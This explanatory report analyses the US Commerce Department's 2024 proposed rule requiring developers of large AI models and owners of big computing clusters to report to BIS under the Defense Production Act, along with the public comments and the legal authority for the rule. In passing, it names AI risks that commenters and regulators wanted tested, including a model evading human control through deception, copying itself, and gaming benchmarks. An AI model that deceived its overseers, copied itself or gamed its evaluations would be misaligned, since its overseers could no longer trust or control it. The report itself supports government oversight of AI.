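# The Commerce Department's 2024 Proposed Rule on Reporting by Developers of Advanced AI Models

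## What the rule would have required

On September 11, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, proposed a rule that would have required anyone in the United States who trained a very large AI model or acquired a very large computing cluster to report to BIS every quarter. The proposal appeared in the Federal Register (2024), and the public had until October 11 to comment. A proposed rule binds nobody until the agency publishes a final version, which BIS never did. In July 2026, eCFR's *Title 15* still did not contain the section the rule would have added.

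BIS is best known for export controls, the licensing rules for sensitive goods and technology leaving the country. It also surveys the American industries that the military depends on. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industrial Base Assessments*, the questionnaires cover topics such as employment, finances, production and research, and the armed services, Congress and industry associations use the resulting reports. Companies that receive a questionnaire must answer it.

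The power to compel those answers comes from the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president steer private industry toward the needs of national defense. Its best-known part lets the president make businesses accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* explains. BIS relied on a lesser-known part, Section 705, which lets the president require information from any person, including for studies of whether industry can support the national defense. Presidents have delegated that power to Commerce, which has passed it to BIS.

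### From the executive order to the proposal

The immediate cause of the proposal was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. According to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024), the order assigned more than 100 tasks to over 50 federal entities. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties under the DPA (Federal Register, 2023).

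One duty applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that have or could easily acquire abilities posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples, which BIS copied into its proposal: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against misuse. The other duty applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, who had to report its existence, location and computing power.

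Biden left the definition of "large" to Commerce, but set default thresholds that would apply until Commerce defined it. The default for most models was 10^26 training operations, where an operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the default was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had just told an audience at Stanford, in remarks reported in *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*, that the department was using the DPA for "a survey requiring companies to share with us every time they train". Three days after the survey went out, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions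 Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that developers "now must share" safety test results with Commerce, although no regulation required this. After BIS mentioned the survey in its September proposal, Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) concluded that the White House had probably meant the survey.

BIS treats survey answers as confidential, so the public knows only their outline. The Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) says that companies reported their safety test results, their plans to train powerful models, and their large computing clusters.

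Biden had asked for information "on an ongoing basis", but a survey goes out once, to companies the government already knows about. Under the existing survey rules, Part 702 of Title 15, a company's duty begins when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends it a questionnaire. The new section, 702.7, would have required developers and cluster owners to work out for themselves whether they were over a threshold and, if so, report to BIS. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the BIS announcement of the proposal, called the January exercise a "pilot survey".

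BIS's reasons, given in the notice's explanatory preamble, all concerned the defense industry. Makers of missiles, radar and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government needed to know how many American companies could build the strongest models, whether those models were reliable enough for military products, and whether they could withstand cyberattacks. It also needed to prepare for adversaries who would use such models as weapons or to develop weapons.

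### The two triggers

Section 702.7 would have applied to every "covered U.S. person", a term that includes citizens, permanent residents, organizations set up under US law and their foreign branches, and any individual located in the United States. There was no exception for universities or nonprofits. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) notes that BIS mentioned branches but not subsidiaries, which suggests that a subsidiary organized abroad would not have been covered. An American engineer working there would still have been a covered person, and BIS did not explain whether an employee "conducts" a training run.

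A covered person had to notify BIS on engaging in, or planning within six months, either of two "applicable activities":

- conducting any AI model training run that uses more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with networking above 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, "without sparsity".

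AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, and BIS counted this combined step as two operations. "Without sparsity" excludes the higher speeds a chip can reach by skipping zeros. The machines in a cluster need only be "transitively" connected, so if A links to B and B links to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster. BIS did not specify a number format. Chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so whether a cluster met the threshold could depend on which rating its owner used.

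A cluster at the reporting threshold, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, would need at least 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform the 10^26 operations that would have made a training run reportable. Real training runs do not sustain that maximum. At 40% utilization the run would take about 29 days, so the cluster threshold roughly marks a machine that can finish a threshold-sized training run in a month. A cluster half as fast would need about 58 days at the same utilization. Its owner would not have had to report the hardware, but anyone who used it for the full 58 days would have had to report the run. If each chip managed 10^15 operations per second, a cluster would need 100,000 of them to reach the threshold.

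BIS wrote that it had included the order's technical conditions and was seeking comment on updated ones. Its proposed definition of a cluster, however, differs from the order's in two ways. BIS raised the networking speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, as Mayer Brown pointed out, which would exclude some clusters with slower links. It also dropped the condition that the machines sit together in a single data center. Machines spread over several sites might therefore count as one cluster, although the definition still uses the phrase "data center networking", which leaves some doubt.

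The rule also differed from Biden's order by applying the threshold of 10^26 operations to a training *run* rather than a *model*. Developers usually train a model in stages, with a long first stage on broad data and further stages that shape its behavior. If the first stage takes 9 × 10^25 operations and a later one takes 3 × 10^25, the model's total of 1.2 × 10^26 is over the order's threshold. It is over the rule's threshold only if the stages count as one run. BIS defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data", which could mean each stage or all of them together.

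The order's hardware requirement covered anyone who *possessed* a large cluster, but the trigger in 702.7 is *coming into* possession of one, which happens once. Read literally, the rule would not have required a company to notify BIS of a cluster it had bought years earlier. BIS is very unlikely to have intended that, since it wrote in the preamble that companies which "have developed" large clusters would have to report. It also did not settle whether a developer that rents a cluster from a cloud company comes into possession of it.

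The training trigger is also broader than the rule's stated purpose. The preamble describes the requirements as intended for dual-use foundation models, but the operative text covers "any AI model". A company that spent 10^26 operations on a weather model would have had to notify BIS, however harmless the model. The breadth may have been deliberate, because a developer can count operations in advance, but nobody knows before training whether a model will have dangerous abilities. The rule is narrower than the order for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Section 702.7 omits the order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for those models, which a cluster at the hardware threshold could in theory perform in under 17 minutes. BIS promised to deal with them in a separate survey.

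### The reporting calendar

Notifications would have been due by email each year on April 15 for the first quarter, July 15 for the second, October 15 for the third and January 15 for the fourth. Each would have had to include the applicable activities planned for the following six months. The first message could have been short and, in Steptoe's reading, "fairly general", because the detail would come later in reply to questions from BIS.

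A covered person would have had 30 calendar days to answer BIS's questions after BIS sent them. If BIS told the person that a notification or answer was incomplete, the person would have had 14 days to submit a corrected version, and another 14 days each time the correction was still incomplete. If BIS wanted an answer clarified, the person would have had seven days to respond but could have asked for more time. The proposed rule set no deadlines for BIS.

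A person who filed a notification one quarter and had nothing further to report would still have had to send an "affirmation of no applicable activities" on each of the next seven quarterly dates, a period of almost two years. After seven consecutive affirmations, the duty to report would have lapsed until a new activity triggered it again.

Suppose the rule had been in force from the start of 2025, and a developer planned a single large training run for September of that year. The January 15 notification covers plans only through July 15, so the developer first reports the run in the April 15 notification, which covers plans through October 15. If BIS sends questions on May 1, the developer must answer by May 31. If BIS asks for a clarification on July 1, the developer must respond by July 8. The run takes place in September as planned, and the developer starts no other.

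| Date | What the developer files |
|---|---|
| April 15, 2025 | First notification: run planned for September |
| July 15, 2025 | Second notification: run still planned |
| October 15, 2025 | Last notification: run carried out in September |
| January 15, 2026 | First affirmation of no applicable activities |
| April 15, 2026 to April 15, 2027 | Second to sixth affirmations, one each quarter |
| July 15, 2027 | Seventh and last affirmation |

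One month of training thus produces ten filings over 27 months, apart from any answers to questions.

The October notification in this example depends on a point that BIS treated inconsistently. The preamble said reports would cover activities during the quarter just ended as well as planned ones, but the paragraph of 702.7 on the content of notifications mentions only planned ones. If that paragraph governed alone, the July notification would have been the last, and the affirmations would have ended a quarter earlier. The two parts of the notice also measure the six months differently. The preamble counts from the end of the quarter, so the April notification would cover plans through September 30, while BIS's own example in 702.7 extends the period to October 15. The April notification would therefore have to include a run planned for October 5 under the example but not under the preamble.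 BIS did not define "plans". It defined "knowledge" by reference to its export control rules but never used the word in the section's requirements.

### What BIS would have asked

The substance of the reporting lay in the questions. BIS had to cover four topics, which it took almost word for word from the order:

- current and planned work on training, developing or producing dual-use foundation models, with the physical and cyber protections around the training;
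- who owns and who holds the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and that a thief would need to copy), and how the company protects them;
- the results of red-team testing, meaning structured attempts to find dangerous abilities or flaws, along with the measures the company took in response;
- other information on the models' safety and reliability, or on activities or risks that raise national security concerns.

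All of this concerns models, and nearly all of it concerns dual-use foundation models, so the maker of the weather model might have had little to report. But a company that notified BIS only because of a new cluster could have faced questions about every dual-use foundation model it was developing. These could have included models far below 10^26 operations, because the definition of a dual-use foundation model sets no minimum amount of computing.

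The list in 702.7 omits the location and total computing power of clusters, although Biden had told Commerce to collect both. Several law firms told their clients that reports would include such details. Egan, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty*, wrote that reports would cover the location of activities, and Orrick's *Proposed AI Reporting Requirements Tracking the Development of Foundational AI Models* (2024) listed both location and computing power. That is a fair summary of the order, which BIS restated in its preamble, but not of the list. The omission may have made little difference in practice, because BIS wrote that its questions "must address, but may not be limited to" the four topics, so it could have asked every cluster owner for an address. A company preparing for the rule could not have told from the list whether BIS would ask for this or what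 else it might ask.

Under the red-team topic, a company would have had to report the results of any testing it had done, but nothing in 702.7 would have required it to test. Biden's order had tied these reports to testing guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, Commerce's standards agency. BIS left that link out, so two companies could have reported results from quite different tests.

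### How many companies, and how much work

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It said the model threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". Zero was probably too low even then, since Commerce wrote the following month that companies had already reported having large clusters. Some of those clusters, though, might not have met the higher networking-speed threshold. BIS expected the number of companies to grow as the technology advanced, and noted that raising the thresholds could limit that growth.

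BIS estimated that the reporting would take 5,000 hours a year for all respondents together. With 15 companies, that comes to about 333 hours each, or roughly 83 hours per quarter, which is two weeks of one person's time. With five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, a 2025 filing to renew the paperwork clearance that covers all BIS surveys of this kind, gives an average of 11 hours, about a thirtieth of the 333-hour figure. The same clearance allows for some 308,000 hours a year across 28,000 companies, which is why BIS could treat another 5,000 as too small to need a new estimate. For a company able to pay for 10^26 operations of training, 333 hours is a trivial amount of work. However, BIS did not show how it had arrived at the 5,000 hours, and the real burden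 would have depended on questions it had not yet written.

### No power to approve or block

Section 702.7 would not have let BIS approve, delay or forbid a training run, a cluster or the release of a model. Steptoe wrote that the rule would "solely empower BIS to collect data". The developer in the example could have started training in September without having answered BIS's questions. It would have violated a reporting deadline and been subject to the penalties that already apply to ignored surveys, but the training itself would have been lawful.

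The rule set no safety standard that a model had to meet before release, and no filing date depended on the release. If the developer in the example had finished training in late September and released the model in the first week of October, its next notification would have been due on October 15. If BIS had sent its questions about the finished model the next day, the test results would have been due on November 15, more than a month after the release. Officials had sometimes described a more ambitious aim. When the survey began, Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", and that companies had to meet that standard.

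The reports could still have led to binding rules later. Mayer Brown expected them to inform further licensing controls on AI, and Egan and colleagues thought the reports might shape export restrictions on the models themselves, which then faced few.

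## What commenters wanted changed

BIS invited comments on every part of the proposal, and in particular on how often developers should report, how BIS should collect and store their answers, and where it should set the reporting thresholds. Comments on the docket, BIS-2024-0047, were due by October 11, 2024. Agencies ordinarily answer comments in the explanatory text of a final rule, but BIS never issued one.

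Much of the industry's case came from trade associations, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024). These three wanted fewer reports, clearer instructions and better protection for the answers companies submit, but none asked BIS to drop the rule. Research and advocacy groups concerned about dangerous AI mostly supported the rule, and several wanted it broadened.

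### How often to report

The Chamber wanted one report a year. After surveying its members, it said the burden was mainly coordination. Each report would need contributions from the teams that run a company's computing infrastructure, build its models, test them and forecast its customers' demand for computing, and from their lawyers. CCIA and SIIA would have accepted a report every six months. CCIA also wanted 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's questions, and pointed out that BIS's staff would have to read the reports each quarter.

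All three associations called BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year too low, though none offered its own figure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also treated the average of 333 hours per company as a maximum, although that average would have risen if fewer than 15 companies had reported. The best reply to the associations came from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that backed the quarterly schedule. Its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) argues that compliance costs are minimal compared with the cost of developing a large model or running a cluster. This would be true even if compliance took several times as many hours as BIS estimated.

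SIIA also worried about start-ups. Few could pay for 10^26 operations, but the rule covered plans as well as actual training. Mozilla (2024), the organization behind the Firefox browser, asked when an idea becomes "planned". A start-up with an early project and no money to carry it out might not think to tell BIS, or might file an unnecessary notification.

The groups that wanted a wider rule generally accepted quarterly reports but worried about what could happen between reports. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, proposed that companies tell BIS promptly, for example within one business week, if they unexpectedly decide to conduct a reportable training run. Otherwise, companies might have an incentive to start risky runs just after filing.

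The proposals would lead to very different delays for a developer that files on January 15, decides the next day to train a model at the threshold, and finishes 29 days later, in mid-February.

| Schedule | BIS first learns of the run | Time since the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt notice (MIRI) | Late January | Run still under way |
| Quarterly (BIS) | April 15 | Two months |
| Every six months (CCIA, SIIA) | July 15 | Five months |
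| Annual (U.S. Chamber of Commerce) | January 15 of the next year | Eleven months |

Annual reports would also give BIS no advance notice of anything planned for the second half of the year, because notifications would look only six months ahead. Reports every six months would be just frequent enough to cover the whole year. Combined with prompt notice of unplanned runs, they would have given the trade associations less paperwork and MIRI most of what it wanted, although none of these groups proposed the combination.

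Some commenters wanted companies to report new abilities as well as new training runs. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) made five recommendations for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The first was that companies give BIS a running overview of their safety and security measures and report "unforeseen system behaviors" within a week of discovering them. Palisade Research, another AI safety group, suggested a five-day deadline for reporting major capability improvements with imminent implications for national defense. A model can gain abilities after its main training run, so these deadlines address a real gap. They are also harder to apply than MIRI's, because a company would have to judge which abilities it should have foreseen or which matter to national defense.

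*Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from Encode Justice, a youth movement on AI policy, proposed letting BIS request information off schedule in the two weeks before or after a large training run begins and in the two weeks before a model's release. It cited press reports that a leading developer gave its safety team nine days to test a model and then released it, and that the team judged the model unsafe on further review. Employees' accounts differed. Encode Justice calculated that BIS might not have heard of such a case for two and a half months under the proposed schedule. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also asked that BIS be able to request reports between quarters.

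### Whether training compute picks out the risky models

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, made the sharpest criticism of the thresholds. It thought the government would benefit from data on the AI industry, but called computing power "a poor measure of AI model risk". It argued that a model that took enormous computation might be harmless, while a smaller model that performed better might be dangerous and go unnoticed. It wanted thresholds based on performance, which would change as models improved. Commerce's own AI Safety Institute had recommended in draft guidelines in July 2024 that developers assess risk by capabilities, so two parts of the department would have used different standards to classify models.

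MIRI supported the rule but acknowledged that a model can become more capable without a larger training run, through better algorithms, further training on a narrow subject, access to outside tools, or more computation when the model answers a question. OpenAI's o1, released a month earlier, had demonstrated the last of these. MIRI said that better algorithms were halving the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that rate held for two years from October 2024, performance that had taken 10^26 operations, the proposed threshold, would take 1.25 × 10^25. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

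MIRI wanted BIS to keep using compute, as the best measure available. Encode Justice and the Center for AI Policy also accepted it as an interim measure. The strongest reason to use compute is that a developer can count operations before training begins. A performance threshold could have caught small models that turned out to be strong, but replacing the compute threshold with one would have meant giving up advance notice. Performance is also an imperfect guide to risk because, as the Center for Data Innovation acknowledged, the relationship between a model's capability and its potential for harm can be unclear.

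The two sides judged the threshold partly by different purposes. The threshold of 10^26 operations is a crude test of which models are dangerous, but it is quite a good way to find the companies able to build the largest models, which BIS gave as one of its reasons for the rule. Even a harmless weather model of that size would be relevant for that purpose.

Several commenters asked for regular reviews of the thresholds, but their reasons implied different changes. Mozilla wanted a review at least every six months so that the rule would stay focused on the frontier and not spread to smaller developers, which implies raising the threshold as training runs grow. MIRI thought BIS might have to lower it as algorithms improved. Encode Justice wanted revisions twice a year because it expected that within five years models might match the best of 2024 with a fraction of the computation.

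BIS said in the Federal Register that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing a study of large models that Rahman, Owen and You had published in April 2024, five months before the proposal. It estimated that zero to 15 companies would be over either reporting threshold. Quarterly notifications would have helped test that estimate by giving BIS a running count of training runs above 10^26 operations, but the rule never took effect, so BIS never got the data. Outside estimates of the number of models can't be compared directly with BIS's range because BIS was counting companies, and one company might train five models above the threshold while another owned a large cluster and trained none.

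CCIA and SIIA also wanted BIS to adopt a common method of counting operations, and both recommended the principles that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed. Chaudhry suggested that 10^19 operations per second might be a better cluster threshold than 10^20, arguing that such a machine could train a model using 10^26 operations in roughly three months. A machine at the lower threshold would take about 116 days at its theoretical maximum speed and about 289 days at 40% utilization, so that threshold would cover many machines that could reach 10^26 operations only by running for most of a year.

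Encode Justice also found a flaw in the separate threshold for models trained "primarily" on biological data, which BIS planned to handle in another survey. If "primarily" means more than half, the threshold would cover a model whose data are 60% biological but not one whose data are 40% biological, even if the second model trains on twice as much data in total and so on a third more biological data. Encode Justice suggested using either a stated percentage or a fixed quantity of biological data, and admitted both had drawbacks.

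### What BIS should ask

SIIA argued that BIS's broad, open-ended questions could defeat the agency's purpose, because an overwhelming volume of answers would be less useful than answers to a short list of questions tied to national defense. CCIA wanted BIS to develop a standard questionnaire through open consultation and to list activities that do not count as training. The Center for AI Policy supported the rule but asked BIS to clarify what information companies would have to provide.

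SIIA's requests also suggest what the January survey covered. SIIA wanted companies to be able to explain that they often put safeguards in the finished application as well as in the model, and that the right safeguards may matter more than whether to "pause" development. It wanted the questions to reflect that outside evaluators are usually not in a position to decide whether a model is suitable for release. It also warned that the benchmarks BIS was collecting were imperfect and could be gamed.

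The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, noted that because the collection would continue indefinitely, BIS could change both its questions and how it used the answers. Encode Justice considered this flexibility a strength, since a fixed list of questions would soon be out of date. CCIA and SIIA requested advance consultation on each revision, which would have given companies some warning while still letting BIS change the questions.

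METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) offers a more precise solution on red-team testing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, noted that BIS had named specific tests in the preamble but left them out of section 702.7. It proposed adding to that section the tests of whether a model makes biological weapons easier to obtain, finds and exploits software flaws, uses tools to influence real events, or can copy itself. It also wanted to restore the link to testing guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had since appeared in draft. With these changes, companies would have known which results BIS wanted.

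METR also caught a smaller mistake. BIS copied the order's wording and asked about measures "to improve performance on these red-team tests". If a test measures how well a model helps someone plan a biological attack, better performance means the model is more dangerous. METR suggested replacing "performance" with "safety".

The Future of Life Institute wanted much more detail about the tests. In the second of the five recommendations, Chaudhry asked for the raw data, the anomalous results that companies tend to discard, and an anonymous profile of each evaluator, including experience and any financial ties to the developer. Chaudhry gave an example of how averages can hide the most important results. Suppose 100 biologists test a model and find that it makes them 10% more effective, on average, at developing a weapon. Ten of them might have gained 20% and another ten nothing, and the government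 needs to know about the first ten. Raw data would reveal this, but it might also contain any weapons advice the testers obtained. As a fallback, Chaudhry suggested reporting the range and distribution of the results, which would show the same pattern without the dangerous text.

Several groups doubted that BIS should rely on companies' own accounts. Chaudhry's third recommendation was a confidential channel through which workers could report national security risks directly, in case their employer misled BIS or chose the more comfortable of two interpretations. IAPS wanted a voluntary channel that third parties could also use. Palisade Research went furthest, proposing that companies affirm in their reports that no confidentiality agreement would stop employees from using the channel, and that BIS interview employees every quarter, choosing them from a company roster. It also wanted a ban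 on retaliation, but thought an anonymous channel would be worth having even if BIS could not impose one. Palisade's other requests were for companies' forecasts of when dangerous capabilities would arrive and a short summary that non-experts could read.

### Keeping the answers safe

BIS planned to receive notifications by email and to prescribe the form of the detailed answers later. Commenters who agreed on little else disliked this plan. SIIA noted that companies often encrypt an attachment and then send the password in a separate email, so an intruder who gets into the inbox has both. It recommended an isolated system with strict access controls, perhaps modeled on the portal that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, uses to collect companies' statements about secure software. The Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform.

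METR suggested that BIS keep using email but publish an encryption key for its reporting address. Anyone can encrypt a message with such a key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. This removes the need for the password that SIIA worried about. It does not protect the answers once BIS has decrypted and stored them, so METR also asked for access controls and defenses against phishing.

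Storing the reports is the harder problem, because BIS would have held security details from every leading American developer in one place. SIIA cited recent breaches of government-held information, but none at BIS. SIIA and CCIA both wanted BIS to collect less. The trade associations also wanted assurance that the reports would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. BIS had already said it would treat the answers as confidential under Section 705.

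MIRI accepted that the data were extremely sensitive but did not think this justified weaker reporting. It proposed tiers of confidentiality. The highest would cover secret algorithmic advances, which it compared to weapons designs, and probably also the locations of model weights. Test results would go in a middle tier that selected agencies could see, and general information that posed little risk would go in the lowest. Tiers would also help with a disagreement over who besides BIS should see the reports. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, but a warning about a flaw is of little use if BIS doesn't share it. IAPS wanted BIS to consider becoming a clearing house for safety information, and Mozilla wanted it to share known vulnerabilities with open-source developers.

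No storage system could have fully reconciled these demands. MIRI and the Future of Life Institute wanted BIS to collect information such as cluster security procedures and raw test data, and the more of it BIS collected, the more a thief would have gained from a single break-in.

### Universities, open models and cloud companies

Under BIS's definition, "company" may include academic institutions and research centers, but the cost of the hardware would have kept most universities out of the rule. Mozilla worried that nonprofits and research institutions unfamiliar with BIS might lack the resources to work out whether the rule applied to them. Plain guidance from BIS would have addressed most of that concern.

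Open-source projects raise a harder question because they may have no owner. The term "open-source" covers several degrees of openness, and "open-weight" developers publish at least the trained model's weights for anyone to download. Mozilla asked about an American programmer who contributes in the evenings to a project that later passes the threshold. The programmer may not know who started the project, where its leaders live or what they plan. The Center for Data Innovation said that questions about who owns and possesses the weights do not fit a model built by contributors in several countries. It also feared that reporting duties would discourage people from taking part.

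The threat to volunteers was probably smaller than this suggests. The duty would have fallen on whoever conducts a training run, and a run of 10^26 operations needs someone to pay for it. A person who fixes a bug in the code is not obviously conducting the run. But BIS never said so, and a sentence excluding ordinary contributors would have been worth adding. The questions about protecting weights also needed adjusting, because a developer that has published its weights has no theft to prevent. Mozilla argued that openness can improve security by letting more people look for flaws.

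The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also left the position of cloud companies unclear. It announced the proposal as a requirement for the leading AI developers and cloud providers, but the Chamber could not tell whether a company would have to report the same cluster every quarter. CCIA proposed that an owner with no changes to report should only have to confirm that the cluster was still running. BIS had described a similar option in the preamble, where it said that companies without changes could file a simple notification, but it had not included this in section 702.7.

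MIRI wanted a fifth topic added to cover the location, capabilities, usage and security of clusters. It suggested asking about chip inventories, electricity contracts and the procedure for a complete shutdown. It mentioned a fire at a French data center where cutting the power took three hours, and said the government might one day need to halt dangerous AI development. It also wanted cloud companies to provide information about customers who bought large amounts of computing, including some below the reporting threshold, in case those customers were splitting up their work to avoid reporting.

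Chaudhry's last two recommendations were for tracking chips. Chipmakers would report large purchases, data centers would report the number and type of chips they held, and owners would report significant resales. Sellers would at first rely on customers to report the chips' locations, but within a year would have to check those locations by timing signals to and from the chips. Chaudhry recognized that some of the further hardware requirements, such as having chips run only authorized software, might exceed the authority Biden's order gave BIS.

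A registry of this kind would have turned a survey of perhaps 15 companies into continuous tracking of the hardware trade, with far more data to protect. BIS could have adopted just one of the simpler parts, Chaudhry's request that developers report which hardware they had used for each training run. It could then have matched a developer's run to a cloud company's cluster and noticed when only one of the two companies had filed, without asking cloud companies about their other customers.

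## Whether the Defense Production Act supports the rule

The trade associations argued mostly about deadlines, questions and paperwork. Other critics said BIS had no power to issue the rule. A federal agency can impose only duties that Congress has authorized, and Congress had not passed a law on reporting by AI developers, so BIS relied on Section 705 of the Defense Production Act.

### What Section 705 allows

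Section 705 of the Act, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, lets the president obtain information from "any person", "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president can require reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, including from companies that sell nothing to the military. As Levin (2025) points out in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, testimony for the Congressional Research Service, the Act's definition of a person covers individuals, companies, and state and local governments.

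The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power includes "industry studies" of the defense industrial base.

Congress also required the president to issue regulations limiting this power. They must ensure that officials use it only after someone with the authority to do so has defined the inquiry's scope and purpose, and only if no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate and authoritative data. A smaller protection in subsection (b) lets a company keep its original records on site if it supplies certified copies.

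Anyone who willfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would mean little to a company that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. The threat of prison for individuals matters more, and so does the next section of the Act, which allows federal courts to order a company to comply.

The confidentiality rule covers information that the president deems confidential or that a company asks the government to treat as confidential. Officials may not publish or disclose it unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer. Mozilla asked BIS to share known vulnerabilities with open-source developers, but the rule would have restricted this whenever the reporting company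 had asked for confidentiality. It is less clear whether BIS could have passed reports to another agency. Until 1992, a separate clause in the section barred disclosure of old price-control records "either to the public or to another Federal agency", but the surviving rule does not mention other agencies.

### From the president to BIS

In Executive Order 13603 of March 2012, President Obama delegated most of the president's powers under Title VII of the Act, including Section 705, to the heads of agencies that carry out the Act's programs. The order allows them to delegate those powers further, as Commerce did to BIS. It also directs Commerce to analyze whether industry can support the national defense and to recommend ways to make particular industries more competitive internationally. Section 704 lets the president issue whatever regulations are appropriate to carry out the Act.

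This chain of delegation does not depend on Biden's AI order. Levin told Congress in June 2025 that the 2012 delegations were still in place.

Obama's order lists the programs for which agencies may issue subpoenas, and Commerce's industry analyses are not on the list. The omission might have mattered if a company had refused to answer, but BIS was proposing a regulation, which Section 705 allows as an alternative to a subpoena.

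### The government's case

BIS had to show that its questions concerned the "national defense". The Act defines that term as programs for military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and a few other purposes, together with "any directly related activity". The term also includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The original 1950 definition mainly covered the armed forces and atomic energy. According to Levin, Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009.

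In the Federal Register, BIS quoted only the first sentence of the Act's definition of "national defense." This was an odd choice, because the second sentence, which covers critical infrastructure protection, would have helped its case. One of BIS's worries was that adversaries would use AI to attack the country, and attacks on infrastructure are an obvious example.

BIS said the government might need the information to decide whether to stimulate the development of advanced models, which models were fit for military products, and whether to invest in countermeasures against dangerous abilities. BIS also cited the Act's finding that the international competitiveness of American industry affects its ability to support the national defense. It argued that other countries were building these models into their defenses, so American manufacturers would have to do the same to remain competitive.

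BIS could have tied the rule more closely to the Act's other powers. Title III lets the president use loans, purchases and subsidies to expand the supply of critical technology. As Levin explains, the president must first determine that American industry cannot reasonably be expected to provide what is needed in time. It is hard to see how a president could determine this for advanced AI without knowing which companies were training it and what hardware they had. On this view, the reports are "necessary or appropriate" to administering the Act in the ordinary sense of those words.

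### Supply or safety

*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, makes the most detailed case against using the Act this way. Mehra, then a Yale law student, argues that the Act exists to make sure the country can get what its defense requires. Presidents have used it for weapons, minerals, oil and ventilators. Mehra concedes that Section 705 is broadly worded, but argues that the president's discretion extends only to administering the Act, so information collected under it must serve the same purpose. Advanced AI was not in short supply, and the reports would have gathered "abstract knowledge" about training and testing, which seems more useful for writing future regulations than for securing supplies.

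Mehra supports this with *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 case about an order President Clinton issued under a broadly worded procurement law. In Mehra's account, the appeals court required a clear "nexus", or connection, between the order and the law's purposes. The case is weaker support than this suggests, because the court struck down the order for conflicting with federal labor law. But a court reviewing BIS's rule would very likely have looked for such a connection.

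Twenty state attorneys general, led by Sean Reyes of Utah, made a simpler version of the argument in a letter to Commerce Secretary Raimondo objecting to Biden's order. According to the Utah Attorney General's summary, the Act lets the president order the production of military materials but not "supervise the development" of a new technology. This argument conflates two powers. The power to order production comes from Title I, but the rule relied only on Section 705, which grants a separate power to ask questions.

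The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group that asked BIS to withdraw the rule, called it an inappropriate use of emergency powers. But Section 705 does not require an emergency, and another part of the Act, which Mehra quotes, refers to defense needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, an article for the Institute for Law & AI, reports that President George H.W. Bush objected to peacetime use when he signed a renewal of the Act in 1992. Bush said that collecting industrial data under Section 705 in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. Congress added the sentence on industry studies 11 years later and made no exception for peacetime.

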